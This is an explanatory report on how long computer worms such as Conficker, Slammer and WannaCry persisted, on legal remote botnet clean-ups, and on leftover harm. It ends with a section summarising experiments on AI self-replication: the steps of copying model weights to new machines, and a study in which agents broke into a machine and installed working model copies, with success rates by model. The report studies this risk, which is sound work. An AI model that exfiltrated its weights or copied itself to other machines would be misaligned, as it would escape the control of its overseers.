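Kristoff had better evidence on Slammer, a 376-byte worm that attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. It infected about 75,000 machines, although Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier.

Each server infected with Slammer sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed, which overloaded whole networks. Many operators responded by blocking port 1434, the numbered channel through which the worm entered. Slammer existed only in memory, like Code Red, but it still outlasted the outbreak by years.

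Kaspersky, an antivirus company, counted 711 computers in almost 50 countries sending out the Slammer worm on 8 March 2011 (*The decline and fall of Slammer?*, 2011). Four days later it counted 296, in 18 countries. The number of machines these computers attacked each day fell from over 200,000 to about 15,000. Shortt's *Port 1434* (2011) reports a similar drop at DShield, a project that collects firewall logs, from 60,921 recorded probes on 8 March to 1,411 on 11 March.

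Kaspersky considered several causes for the decline. Japan's earthquake of 11 March came too late to start it, and too few of the targets were in Japan for the earthquake to matter. Microsoft had released patches that week, but none was for SQL Server, and machines that had missed a 2002 patch were unlikely to install a new one. A large internet provider might have begun blocking the port, but the decline affected China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain, and no single provider operated in all of them.

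In a comment under Shortt's post, a reader at the university in Aachen listed the sources of the Slammer traffic reaching his network around 9 March. A single address accounted for two-thirds of it, which suggests that a few machines produced most of the traffic. The loss of a few busy servers could explain why attacks fell much more than the number of attackers did, but not why more than half of the attackers disappeared in four days. Another reader wondered whether somebody had patched the servers without permission, but had no evidence.

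Slammer did not vanish completely that month. In *Take Back Wednesday?*, Ullrich (2016) found about 50 addresses a day probing its port in November 2016, compared with 20,000 to 30,000 in 2003 and 2004. Removing known research scanners left 28, and he could not tell whether those were infected. SearchSecurity's *SQL Slammer worm makes a comeback 14 years later* reports that the security company Check Point saw a spike in Slammer activity around the same time, which makes it more likely that some copies were still running.

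The best evidence that Slammer has since disappeared comes from APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), in which Kristoff describes monitoring about 300 widely distributed systems for several weeks without receiving any copies. An infected server on a slow, one-megabit-per-second line would send about 300 copies a second. If the worm chose its targets evenly, about 40 copies would reach 300 addresses over three weeks, so even one infected server that could reach the open internet would probably have been detected.

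Kristoff acknowledged that copies might remain on private networks or behind the port filters. Many of the filters that contained Slammer are still in place 20 years later, which makes it harder to confirm that the worm is gone.

### WannaCry after the kill switch

WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact a domain name that nobody had registered, and stopped if a server answered. A researcher registered the name on the day of the outbreak without knowing that this would halt the worm. Mackenzie calls this a "lucky break" in *WannaCry Aftershock*.

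WannaCry's single kill-switch domain gave defenders more control than all of Conficker's domains, which never stopped infected machines from spreading the worm. According to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), machines that WannaCry reaches while the kill switch is working neither stay infected nor try to infect others. The worm can still encrypt files and spread on a network that can't reach the domain, either because it has no internet connection or because its firewall blocks the domain as malicious.

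Kryptos Logic, a security company, identified about 727,000 addresses as likely victims from roughly two weeks of calls to the domain. In December 2018 the domain received calls from 220,648 addresses in one day and almost 640,000 in a week, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage*. These counts can't be used to calculate a rate of decline, but they show that the worm was still on a great many networks 19 months after the outbreak.

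Copies altered to get past the kill switch also circulate. Sophos, the security company where Mackenzie worked, recorded more than 4.3 million WannaCry attacks in August 2019, most of them by just 11 variants. It said the worm had become "more broken" and knew of only two updated releases, both within days of the outbreak. IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* instead reports that criminals have deliberately removed the kill switch. Which account is right matters for how much harm the surviving copies can do, but both describe a worm that spreads despite the registered domain.

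The newest figures come from Kaspersky's customers. In Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026), WannaCry is the second most common entry in the ransomware list, encountered by 7.14% of users attacked by ransomware. A year earlier, Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2025. Non-mobile statistics* (2025) gave 7.80%. These percentages also depend on how common other ransomware is, so they are weak evidence of whether WannaCry itself is declining.

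The percentages represent fairly few people. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026) gives WannaCry's share as 5.87%, and a summary of that report on daily.dev (2026) puts the total number of users attacked by ransomware at 77,319, so WannaCry's share is about 4,500 users in three months. Like Trend Micro's figures for Conficker, these are detections, not infected machines.

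### Worms that ended quickly

The Morris worm, written by a graduate student at Cornell, infected at least one in 20 computers on the internet (Orman, 2003, *The Morris Worm*). Administrators spent at least a day fighting it. The internet then had only about 60,000 computers by the usual estimate, mostly at universities and research laboratories. Many administrators knew one another and could share fixes by phone or e-mail.

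Nobody checked that every copy was gone, but the worm could run only on two types of computer, both long obsolete. This is stronger evidence that it is gone than the lack of recent sightings. Its source code still exists, so in the terms used for diseases it is eradicated but not extinct.

Witty attacked firewall products from Internet Security Systems. It began spreading one day after the company announced the flaw it exploited and released a fix. After sending 20,000 packets, each copy overwrote a random part of the computer's hard disk, then repeated this until the machine crashed or somebody restarted it. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) found that it had reached most of its roughly 12,000 potential victims within 45 minutes. Half of the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours, mainly because the worm had crashed them, although filtering and clean-up also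 contributed.

Blaster's population also halved every 12 hours at first, but then it levelled off, so a fast early decline is weak evidence of how long a worm will last. Witty had few ways to recover, because its victims were a small group who cared enough about security to install a firewall, and the damage gave them an urgent reason to repair their machines. Witty is very probably gone, although Shannon and Moore's telescope could not have shown whether every copy had stopped.

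Welchia spread through the same flaw as Blaster, but it was designed to remove Blaster and install Microsoft's patch. It checked the computer's clock and deleted itself once the year was 2004. A wrong clock could have kept a copy running, as with Code Red, but Welchia's patching also reduced the number of machines it could infect. There is little published evidence of how many copies deleted themselves on time.

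### What the long-lived worms have in common

The worms that lasted had a continuing supply of vulnerable machines and did not disable the ones they infected. The number of potential victims mattered less. Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, fewer than Blaster, but evidence of its activity extends at least six years beyond Blaster's. Staying only in memory didn't shorten a worm's life much, since Code Red and Slammer could reinfect a server soon after a restart.

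Witty died out because the damage it did stopped the machines it ran on. WannaCry's encryption is also destructive, but an encrypted computer can still run the worm. Built-in end dates helped stop other worms, although they work only if the clock on every infected computer is right and nobody alters the code. Conficker's variant E had an end date, but it left variant C in place.

Owners made the most difference when they knew about the infection and could fix it together, as with Morris. But Witty had careful owners, few hosts and a destructive payload, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. The whole list has the same problem because there are so few worms to compare.

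The list also leaves out most short-lived worms, because researchers have little to record when a worm fails early. The first version of Code Red is known largely because a successful version followed. The first version's random number generator started from the same value on every machine, so all copies tried the same addresses and the worm never infected many computers. Even Witty's infections are hard to count. Mikko Hypponen (2004), in *Witty once more*, thought that 12,000 was too low because the worm had wrecked many machines before anyone could observe them. The SANS Internet Storm Center received reports of about 20,000 addresses, according to its *Witty Worm Wrap-up* (2004), but that figure may count some machines more than once because their addresses changed.

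The records are also incomplete for worms that lasted, since researchers lost interest in Blaster and Nimda long before anyone could show that the worms had died out. Conficker's record is unusually long partly because sinkholes kept counting it.

Conficker looks typical of large worms that don't disable the machines they infect and aren't programmed to stop on a set date. Code Red and Nimda, the shortest-lived of that group on the available evidence, were still infecting machines eight to ten months after they appeared. We can't tell from this comparison what share of all worms last that long.

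## Can a worm be removed remotely from machines other people own?

How long these worms lasted depended more on the owners of infected machines than on anyone else, and many owners never knew about the infection. Remote disinfection doesn't require them to act. An outside party sends the infected machine a command or program that removes the malware, usually through the channel that the malware's makers built for their own commands. An infected machine contacts a server and follows the instructions it receives, so whoever runs that server can tell the malware to delete itself. If the malware has no delete command, it can often download an update, and the update can be a removal tool. The Conficker sinkholes received the same kind of contact from infected machines but sent nothing back.

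### What defenders considered for Conficker

Conficker's signature check stopped defenders from sending a cleaning program through the daily domain names. Leder and Werner considered another route through version B, which examined attacks from other infected machines and downloaded the attacker's copy if it was newer. A defender could set up a decoy computer, wait for an infected machine to attack it, and respond with a fake attack that pointed to a cleaning program.

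The worm checked the signature on these files too. Version A's key was 1,024 bits long, much shorter than those of its successors. Researchers had already factored a 1,039-bit number at the University of Bonn, where Leder and Werner worked, but the two judged that breaking A's key would still take far too long.

The remaining option was to break into the infected machines. Conficker had security flaws, and Leder, Werner and Martini write in *Proactive Botnet Countermeasures* that these would in theory let an outsider run any command on an infected machine. Defenders could have found the machines with the Bonn scanner and used the flaws to clean them. The Honeynet Project's paper originally explained the flaws, but the Conficker Working Group asked Leder and Werner to leave that section out of the public version. The paper doesn't give the group's reasons, though the explanation would have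 been as useful to criminals as to defenders.

Some people feared that even the scanner might show other hackers how to take over infected machines, because it relied on the worm's incomplete repair of the Windows flaw. Wolfgang Kandek of Qualys thought this far-fetched and doubted that anyone except Conficker's makers could exploit the weakness, according to Computerworld's *Researchers exploit Conficker flaw to find infected PCs*.

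The signature ruled out the safe method, and the remaining one was dangerous. An attack program often has to match the exact version and language of Windows on the target, and a mismatch can crash the machine. Conficker also ran inside a Windows system process shared with other services, so a clumsy removal could have stopped those services too.

Hospitals made the risk of remote removal hard to accept, because nobody scanning from outside could tell which machines were attached to patients. Dittrich, Leder and Werner (2010), in *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets*, collected reports of the worm in hospitals, including on more than 800 computers in Sheffield. These reports are also an argument for removing the worm, because Leder and colleagues note that some infected medical devices had stopped working properly.

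### Consent, law and liability

Researchers had already faced this choice with Kraken, a botnet that also looked for instructions at generated domain names but had no signature check. In 2008 the security company TippingPoint worked out how to send Kraken commands and showed that an update command could start a removal tool. The company left the infected machines alone. David Endler, its director of security research, cited liability and asked, in eWeek's *Kraken Botnet Infiltration Triggers Ethics Debate*, "What if that target system is responsible for someone's life support?" His colleague Pierce disagreed and compared the botnet to a dangerous driver that bystanders shouldn't ignore.

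The Bonn researchers were in the same position with the Storm botnet. They could have ordered every Storm machine to download a program that removed the malware, but they had not tested the program on all versions of Windows. They could also forge messages in Waledac, the spam program that Conficker's variant E installed, so Waledac was far less well protected than Conficker itself.

Leder and colleagues write that running software on somebody's computer without permission is illegal in most countries, whatever the motive. They thought Dutch law might be an exception because it required criminal intent. Even where remote removal was legal, somebody would have to pay if the tool broke a machine.

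Asking every owner first was not practical because a clean-up had to happen quickly. If a botnet's makers noticed it, they could order the remaining machines to block the removal tool. This argument was weaker for Conficker after its makers fell silent in the spring of 2009.

Dittrich and colleagues give arguments for and against remote clean-up without taking a side. The arguments for it are that many owners cannot deal with an infection themselves and would welcome help, that the harm grows the longer a machine stays infected, and that people consider antivirus programs worth having even though they have crashed computers too. The arguments against it are that it never reaches every machine, may interfere with a police investigation and can destroy evidence. One person told the Rendon Group that more private experts would help the police if they didn't fear being drawn into court cases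 over how they had handled evidence.

Leder and colleagues thought that cleaning machines only in countries that agreed would weaken a botnet without removing it. They warned that its makers could adapt the remaining part and that rival criminals could copy the method to install malware of their own. They proposed an international organisation with the authority to act everywhere. The large operations that followed relied on national courts and prosecutors instead.

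### Coreflood, Retadup and Emotet

The Coreflood botnet stole banking passwords and, by the US government's estimate, infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. In April 2011 the government obtained a temporary restraining order against the botnet's unknown operators, which let US marshals seize the control servers and redirect the infected machines' connections to a replacement server. The order came from a civil case and stayed secret until after the raids, according to iTnews' *Offensive action against botnets*.

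That server sent each infected American machine a command to stop running Coreflood. The malware stayed on the disk, so it started again whenever the computer did, contacted the server, and received the same command. The FBI reported that calls from American machines dropped from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000 in less than two weeks, but some of the machines that had stopped calling were still infected and would run Coreflood again after a restart. The FBI sent an uninstall command only where owners had agreed in writing, which covered about 19,000 computers at some two dozen organisations. Other owners depended on antivirus software.

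Retadup was a worm that spread mostly in Latin America and used infected computers to mine cryptocurrency. The Czech antivirus company Avast discovered a flaw in Retadup's control protocol that let a server make the worm delete itself without sending any new program to the infected machine. Most of the control servers were in France. With a prosecutor's approval, the French gendarmerie replaced one with a disinfection server in July 2019, and by late August it had cleaned more than 850,000 machines.

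The server was under French jurisdiction, but most of the infected computers were abroad. Leder and colleagues had expected governments to object if another country's police ran software on computers in their territory, though here the police only sent a reply to the worm's own request. Copies of Retadup that never contacted the server survived, as did the infected shortcuts the worm had left on removable drives. A machine infected by one of these shortcuts would be cleaned the next time it contacted the server, as long as the server kept responding.

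Emotet usually arrived in e-mail attachments, and its makers sold access to the infected machines to other criminals. Police in eight countries took over its servers in January 2021. The German federal police then used Emotet's update function to replace it with a version that could contact only police servers and would uninstall itself on 25 April. The three-month delay probably gave owners time to look for other malware that Emotet had brought in, which the police update did not remove.

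The US Justice Department reported more than 1.6 million infected computers over the preceding nine and a half months, about 45,000 of them in the United States. No agency seems to have published how many carried out the order. The FBI stressed that foreign police had made the replacement on servers abroad, so American machines received the file from a foreign police force and not from the FBI.

Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a single judge authorise remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Before that, judges could issue such warrants only for their own districts, with few exceptions, which made it hard to act against a botnet spread across many districts.

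### PlugX and the infected drives

PlugX is spying software, and one version of it copies itself to USB drives. Investigators attribute it to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the US government says China backs. Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware* reports that it has been found in more than 170 countries. The French security company Sekoia discovered its control server in September 2023, according to Courthouse News. The operators had stopped using the server's internet address, and Sekoia acquired it for about seven dollars. In April 2024, Sekoia reported that between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses were connecting to that address every day.

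These copies of PlugX did not verify who sent their commands, and they had a built-in delete command. Sekoia could have used it immediately but offered to let each country's authorities decide for the machines in that country.

The authorities also had to choose how much to clean. The built-in command removes PlugX from the computer but leaves it on any USB drive, so the owner may reinfect the computer the next time they plug the drive in. Sekoia devised a second method, a small program that would also clean any connected drives. But this meant running new code on a stranger's computer and changing files on a drive that might belong to somebody else. PlugX hides a drive's real contents in a concealed folder, so a mistake could cause people to lose their documents.

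Even the second method would have missed many copies. An order from the server reaches only machines that contact it, and only drives that are plugged in when it arrives. PlugX spreads by USB drive, so it can reach networks with no internet connection, where computers never contact the server.

French police took over the infrastructure by July 2024 and led the international clean-up. By late December, ten countries had established a legal basis for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* gives Sekoia's totals as 59,475 disinfection payloads sent to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address. Computers in the same office may have shared an address, and some computers may have caught PlugX again from a drive and connected again, so the totals don't show how many machines the operation cleaned.

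The American part of the PlugX operation used only a self-delete command. According to the Justice Department, the FBI first tested the command and confirmed that it did not disturb a computer's normal functions or collect its contents. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, starting in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The Record reports that the department was allowed to keep the operation secret until January. Internet providers were to notify the owners on the FBI's behalf, so many owners learned of the search and the removal at the same time.

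The French-led and American totals together come to fewer than 10,000 addresses, computers and networks, about a tenth of the number of addresses Sekoia had seen in a day. The units don't match exactly, but most of the infected machines were clearly in countries that had not joined. The US warrants in this series did not cover computers that caught PlugX from an old drive after 3 January.

### Two ways of coming back

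A botnet can return after a takedown because surviving copies infect new machines, or because its makers start again with new software and servers. Remote disinfection can prevent the first but has little effect on the second.

Emotet was relaunched in November 2021, ten months after the takedown, when machines infected with another piece of malware, TrickBot, began downloading a new version with new encryption and new control servers. The police had cut Emotet's makers off from their old machines, but the makers still had the source code and partners who could supply new victims. The old infections played no visible part in the relaunch.

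Ramnit, a worm that stole banking details, is harder to classify. Europol and several companies, including Symantec, took over its control servers in February 2015, when it had infected an estimated 3.2 million PCs. They did not order the infected machines to remove it. New infections appeared about nine months later, and by January 2017 Ramnit was fifth in IBM's ranking of the most active banking malware. Some of its servers had survived the takedown, so its makers may have resumed work. But Ramnit also copied itself to removable drives and into ordinary program files, so it could keep spreading without its makers. The 2017 ranking suggests that they did resume work, since stolen banking details are worth little unless somebody collects them.

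Conficker has come back only through surviving copies, so a working delete command would have had a more lasting effect on it than one had on Emotet.

### Worms that clean

A counter-worm breaks into vulnerable machines as the original worm did, removes the original and closes the security hole. It does not need the control channel, and it can also reach machines on a private network that never contact an outside server.

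Welchia, a worm that removed Blaster from infected machines in August 2003, caused more trouble on some networks than Blaster did. Before attacking an address, it sent a short signal to check whether a machine was there, and the signals from thousands of copies overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and much of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September it forced the US State Department to suspend its visa checks for several hours. It also restarted computers to finish installing a security patch, even if their owners were using them.

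There is little sign that this harm brought much benefit. Blaster's early decline had already levelled off when Welchia appeared a week after the outbreak. Welchia may have cleaned many machines that others would have infected again, but it produced no visible drop in Blaster.

Dittrich and colleagues asked whether somebody should write a "good worm" against Conficker, and one objection they listed was that no earlier one had been completely good. Conficker also temporarily repaired the Windows flaw on machines it infected, which blocked the usual attack, so a simple counter-worm could have protected healthy machines but not entered infected ones. Leder and Werner mention a modified attack that could get past the repair, but using it would again raise the problems of crashes and consent. A counter-worm's author also cannot test it on every network it will reach or easily call it back, whereas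 the FBI could have stopped sending the PlugX command at any time.

### When remote disinfection has worked

In the successful cases, defenders controlled the server or address that infected machines contacted, and the machines accepted their commands. Retadup and PlugX did not authenticate commands, and the police who seized Emotet's servers could use its update system. A court or prosecutor had approved each operation. The commands were simple enough to test in advance, and most triggered a function the malware already had.

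The disinfection server also has to stay online. In the earlier example, old drives and backups restarted a worm on 1,000 machines a year and kept about 2,100 infected. If each newly infected machine contacts the server and is cleaned within a day on average, only about three are infected at any moment (1,000 ÷ 365). A server that runs for a few months, as in the American PlugX operation, removes the current infections, but the number rises again after it shuts down. Even a permanent server can't clean a machine whose firewall blocks it from contacting the server, and that machine may infect its neighbours indefinitely.

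Conficker came close to meeting these conditions. Infected machines contacted domain names every day, and the defenders already owned those names. Legal authority would have been difficult to obtain in 2009, but later cases suggest that prosecutors could have found a way. The defenders still lacked the makers' signing key. If an arrest had recovered it, the Working Group could have used its sinkholes to clean the machines that contacted them. The failure to identify the makers therefore mattered more than it seemed to when their only remaining power was to send orders, which they never did.

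## What harm do leftover infections do?

Conficker's makers sent their last known order in April 2009, when they installed variant E, which deleted itself on 3 May. Until then, harm could come from the makers' instructions or from the worm's spreading. Afterwards, it came from the spreading or from other criminals who exploited the same neglected computers.

### The fake antivirus sales

From its first week, Conficker was connected to scareware, which is software that warns of invented infections and demands payment to remove them. Version A told infected machines to download a file from TrafficConverter.biz, a site that paid hackers to distribute scareware. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity, at least 179,000 internet addresses sent the site more than 83 million requests in 12 hours on 24 November 2008. The requested page did not exist, so the site apparently gained nothing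 from them. The worm's makers may have been working with the site, or somebody may have wanted to shut it down by drawing traffic and police attention to it.

In April 2009, variant E installed scareware called Spyware Protect 2009, which reached victims. Asghari and colleagues write that it cost $50 to $100 and that close to a million people bought it. That number is almost certainly far too high. Variant E lasted only 26 days and went to machines with version C, of which there were about a million, so nearly every owner would have had to pay. The number also matches the total for an entire scareware ring. *Department of Justice Disrupts International Cybercrime Rings Distributing Scareware*, a U.S. announcement from June 2011, gives that ring 960,000 victims and $72 million in losses over three years. It lists web pages with fake virus scans among the ring's methods and does not mention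 Conficker.

Nobody seems to have published how many sales came through Conficker. If one owner in a hundred had paid, the ring would have taken in between $500,000 and $1 million, around 1% of its total. Other criminals made money from the worm's fame without controlling any infected machines. The Rendon Group describes spam in 2009 that offered Conficker removal kits to collect money or credit card numbers.

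### Did the police catch the worm's makers?

The June 2011 announcement came with arrests, seized computers and a Ukrainian claim that the ring had used Conficker. Some later accounts describe the arrests as the capture of the worm's makers, but the evidence for that is weak.

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, made the strongest claim. According to IT World Canada, it said it had carried out 19 raids and interviewed 16 people, who indicated that they had used Conficker to spread fake antivirus software. An FBI spokeswoman told KrebsOnSecurity only that there were "indications" that a Conficker variant was "one of the delivery mechanisms". Dark Reading's *Two Fake AV Rings Busted By FBI In 'Operation Trident Tribunal'* reported that the FBI had not confirmed that its case and the Ukrainian one were the same. KrebsOnSecurity also noticed that the SBU's photograph of confiscated computers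 was identical to one the agency had issued the previous autumn for a different case.

The two people arrested that week, in Latvia, belonged to a separate group. US prosecutors accused them of spreading scareware through an advertisement on a Minneapolis newspaper's website, which caused about $2 million in losses. The $72 million ring was also older than the worm. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Sergey Kamratov, et al*, dates the alleged scheme to about 2006.

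By January 2017, the United States had prosecuted two members of that ring, a Swede and a Belarusian, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing ‘Scareware’ Scheme Sentenced* (2017). Both had processed the ring's credit card payments, and each received four years in prison. Neither was convicted of writing or releasing Conficker.

The ring may have paid to use some of the infected machines, which would fit the Rendon Group's suspicion that the makers were renting them out, or the makers may have belonged to the ring. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises a New York Times article by Mark Bowden, who had obtained a 2015 paper from a US government journal with restricted circulation. Bowden wrote that most experts now blamed Ukrainian criminals, who found that the worm had attracted too much attention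 to be worth using, but that some experts still disagreed. Version A checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, apparently to avoid infecting computers in Ukraine, which is a small clue that its makers were Ukrainian.

### Damage that needed no orders

The best-documented harm from early 2009 was disruption to organizations' work, not scareware. In January, Conficker got into the French Navy's internal network. The navy quarantined the network, and aircraft at several bases stayed on the ground because crews could not download their flight plans. In February, an infection at Manchester City Council caused an estimated £1.5 million in disruption, and the council banned USB drives, which it suspected of bringing in the worm.

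These incidents happened while the makers could still reach many infected machines, but the worm's attempts to spread were enough to disrupt an office without any instructions from them. Many organisations set Windows to lock an account after a few wrong passwords, and version B tried more than 240 passwords against shared folders. A single infected computer could therefore lock colleagues out of their accounts even if it never guessed a password correctly. When an administrator unlocked the accounts, the next round of guesses could lock them again. The guessing also slowed the servers that check passwords, and the search for new victims could congest the local network.

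Conficker kept causing harm after its makers' last known order. In January 2010, nine months after that order, it infected the network of Greater Manchester Police. As a precaution, the force was disconnected for three days from the Police National Computer, the UK's shared police database. Officers had to ask other forces to run routine checks on vehicles and people.

Much of the disruption in the French and Manchester police cases, including the grounded aircraft and the blocked database, came from the quarantine rather than directly from the worm. The people in charge could not be sure what would happen next on an infected network. A leftover infection can therefore disrupt an organisation even if it does nothing except spread, because the organisation has to treat it as potentially dangerous.

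Hospitals were less able to cope with such interruptions. Conficker infected more than 800 computers in Sheffield's hospitals in early 2009. Separately, researchers in Bonn noted that some infected medical devices had stopped working properly. The published reports don't show whether any patient was harmed.

Evidence from factories is thinner still. In a comment under the KrebsOnSecurity article, a consultant described visiting a company with more than 100,000 employees in late 2009. He gave an employee a new USB drive to copy some files, and it came back infected. The employee knew about the worm, but neither he nor the company's antivirus software had been able to remove it. He had administrator rights and used the same computer to connect to equipment worth millions. The comment is unverified and mentions no damage, but it does show how an office could get used to an infection that caused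 no obvious trouble.

### A second infection on the same machines

Conficker also disabled automatic updates and antivirus software, which could leave a computer open to other malware. To see how often infected machines had a second infection, Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker logs with logs from a sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a botnet that criminals used to steal banking details.

During six weeks at the end of 2014, the GameOver Zeus sinkhole recorded about 1.9 million addresses and the Conficker sinkhole 12 million. About 284,000 addresses appeared in both, which is 15% of the GameOver Zeus list. When Asghari and colleagues compared the lists one day at a time, the overlap fell to 6%.

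Both percentages are shares of GameOver Zeus addresses. The same 284,000 addresses make up only 2.4% of the much longer Conficker list, so most computers with Conficker probably did not also have GameOver Zeus.

The overlap is also uncertain because the logs record internet addresses, not machines. If an office has Conficker on an old desktop and GameOver Zeus on a new laptop, and both use the same address, the comparison counts them as one computer with two infections. A false match can also occur when a provider reassigns an address from a customer with Conficker to one with GameOver Zeus.

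Changing addresses can also hide a real match, for example when a computer with both infections contacts one sinkhole in the morning and the other in the evening, after its address has changed. Comparing the lists day by day removes most false matches from reassigned addresses, but not those from shared ones. It also misses computers with both infections that contact the two sinkholes on different days or from different addresses. The true figure could therefore be above or below 6%.

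Coincidence alone is unlikely to explain why 15% of GameOver Zeus addresses also appear in the Conficker logs. If the two infections were unrelated and spread evenly, Conficker's 12 million addresses would have to be 15% of all addresses in use. That would put the total at 80 million, but the internet has billions. However, infections are not spread evenly, and both may have been common on the same badly maintained networks. Asghari and colleagues also cite a study of 85 blacklists of suspicious addresses, which found that independent lists typically overlapped by less than 1%. The comparison is loose because blacklists may record very different kinds of abuse.

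Even a real overlap between the two infections would not show that Conficker let GameOver Zeus in. Somebody who never updates Windows and opens every attachment could catch both separately, and removing only Conficker would leave them almost as exposed. Internet providers can still use the Conficker logs to identify customers who are likely to have a neglected computer. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend that national clean-up programmes commit providers to acting on such logs even after defenders have neutralised the botnet.

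### Was containment enough?

A year after the scareware episode, eWeek's *Conficker* quoted Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure calling the worm a "headless botnet" whose makers had done nothing for 12 months. The article's comparison with the Rustock botnet supports treating the remaining infections as a tolerable nuisance. Rustock had 1.6 to 2.4 million machines and sent nearly a third of the world's spam, while Conficker had almost 6.5 million and sent essentially none. A researcher told the Rendon Group that other malware was doing far more tangible damage.

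On this view, cleaning up Conficker would have been a poor use of effort, since the same work on an active botnet would prevent more theft and spam. One member of the Working Group had similarly complained that Conficker drew attention away from Zeus.

The opposing view is that millions of vulnerable computers remained open to takeover. Vincent Weafer of Symantec told eWeek that the threat "remains a viable one". In a 2011 interview with LAist, Bowden said that the daily lists of infected computers still included big networks within the FBI, the Pentagon and large corporations, and that Conficker could do something threatening "at any moment". A member of the Working Group was less worried. He wrote in SecurityWeek's *Two Years After the Conficker Worm, Are We Still At Risk?* that somebody might try to seize the machines but probably wouldn't, and estimated that about two million PCs still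 had version A or B.

The main danger was that the botnet's makers would get hold of a lapsed domain name, since they presumably still had the signing key. A stranger who bought one would have lacked the key.

Conficker's makers also had a way around the blocked domain names, because machines with version C could pass updates to one another. But that part of the botnet shrank quickly. The Rendon Group reports more than a million addresses with version C in April 2009 and 300,000 to 400,000 in early December, and by 2011 SecurityWeek described it as dead or quickly dying. Version C did not infect new machines by itself, so nothing replaced the copies that owners removed. The older versions kept spreading and lasted much longer, but the makers could reach them only through the domain names.

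Nobody is known to have recaptured the botnet in the 17 years since the last order. Containment was therefore enough to prevent the attack people feared most, although it relied on somebody continuing to hold the domain names. It did not spare organisations from lockouts and quarantines, and it did not protect owners whose computers were open to other malware.

Conficker's design kept the remaining harm low, mainly because the code did nothing new without orders. Each copy kept looking for computers to infect, defending itself and checking for updates, but it contained no instruction to steal data, delete files or attack a website. WannaCry, by contrast, encrypts files without waiting for a command. An AI system that chose its own next steps might also lack Conficker's limit. Conficker's signature check kept other criminals from using the update system, and variant E's end date removed the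 scareware. The worm used little processing power and network capacity, which left most infected computers usable but also gave their owners less reason to clean them up.

Conficker's makers chose these features for their own purposes, and defenders had no control over them. If version B had included an instruction to erase every disk on a certain date, blocking the domain names would not have prevented the erasure.

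## What have experiments shown about AI systems that copy themselves?

Researchers who had taken Conficker apart could predict where it would look for instructions and how it would attack. A self-copying AI could work out its own way into each machine, but it would have to transfer far more data. A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. A working copy also needs software to run the model (called inference) and a harness, the program through which the model types commands and reads the results. A model with nine billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, about 12 million times the size of the Slammer worm.

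Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Claude and GPT models run on servers their companies control, so one of them would have to get its weights off those servers before it could copy itself.

Anthropic's researchers divide self-copying into five steps, according to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* on the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz. The model finds a target, gains the right to run code on it, transfers its weights and software, and starts inference there. The new copy then starts again from the first step.

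### Testing the steps separately

Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining money and computers, getting model weights out of a protected system, installing a model on a new machine and keeping it running there. None of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the component tasks. In *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, models failed mainly because they lost track of earlier information and because groups of agents made poor joint decisions.

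Models did much better when they didn't have to break in first. In an earlier test that gave it direct access to the target machine, Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts. The test did not show whether a model could break in by itself or whether its copy could then do the same.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). In each run, they gave an agent one prompt telling it to break into a second machine, find login details there and install a working copy of a model and its harness. Both machines were on an isolated network. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

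The Qwen models installed their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Those runs therefore measured skill at installing a model rather than self-copying in the strict sense.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
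| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Counting refusals as failures changes some of these results substantially. On that measure, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 7% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 15%. In the Claude series, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, an improvement between generations too large to be chance. Model size mattered less than might be expected, since Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well as a model more than four times as large.

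Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make further copies. They started each run from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, and gave the new agent a different kind of weakness to find. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of the second-stage runs and 6% of the third-stage runs. With only one attempt at each stage, it would complete all three about 0.1% of the time (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06).

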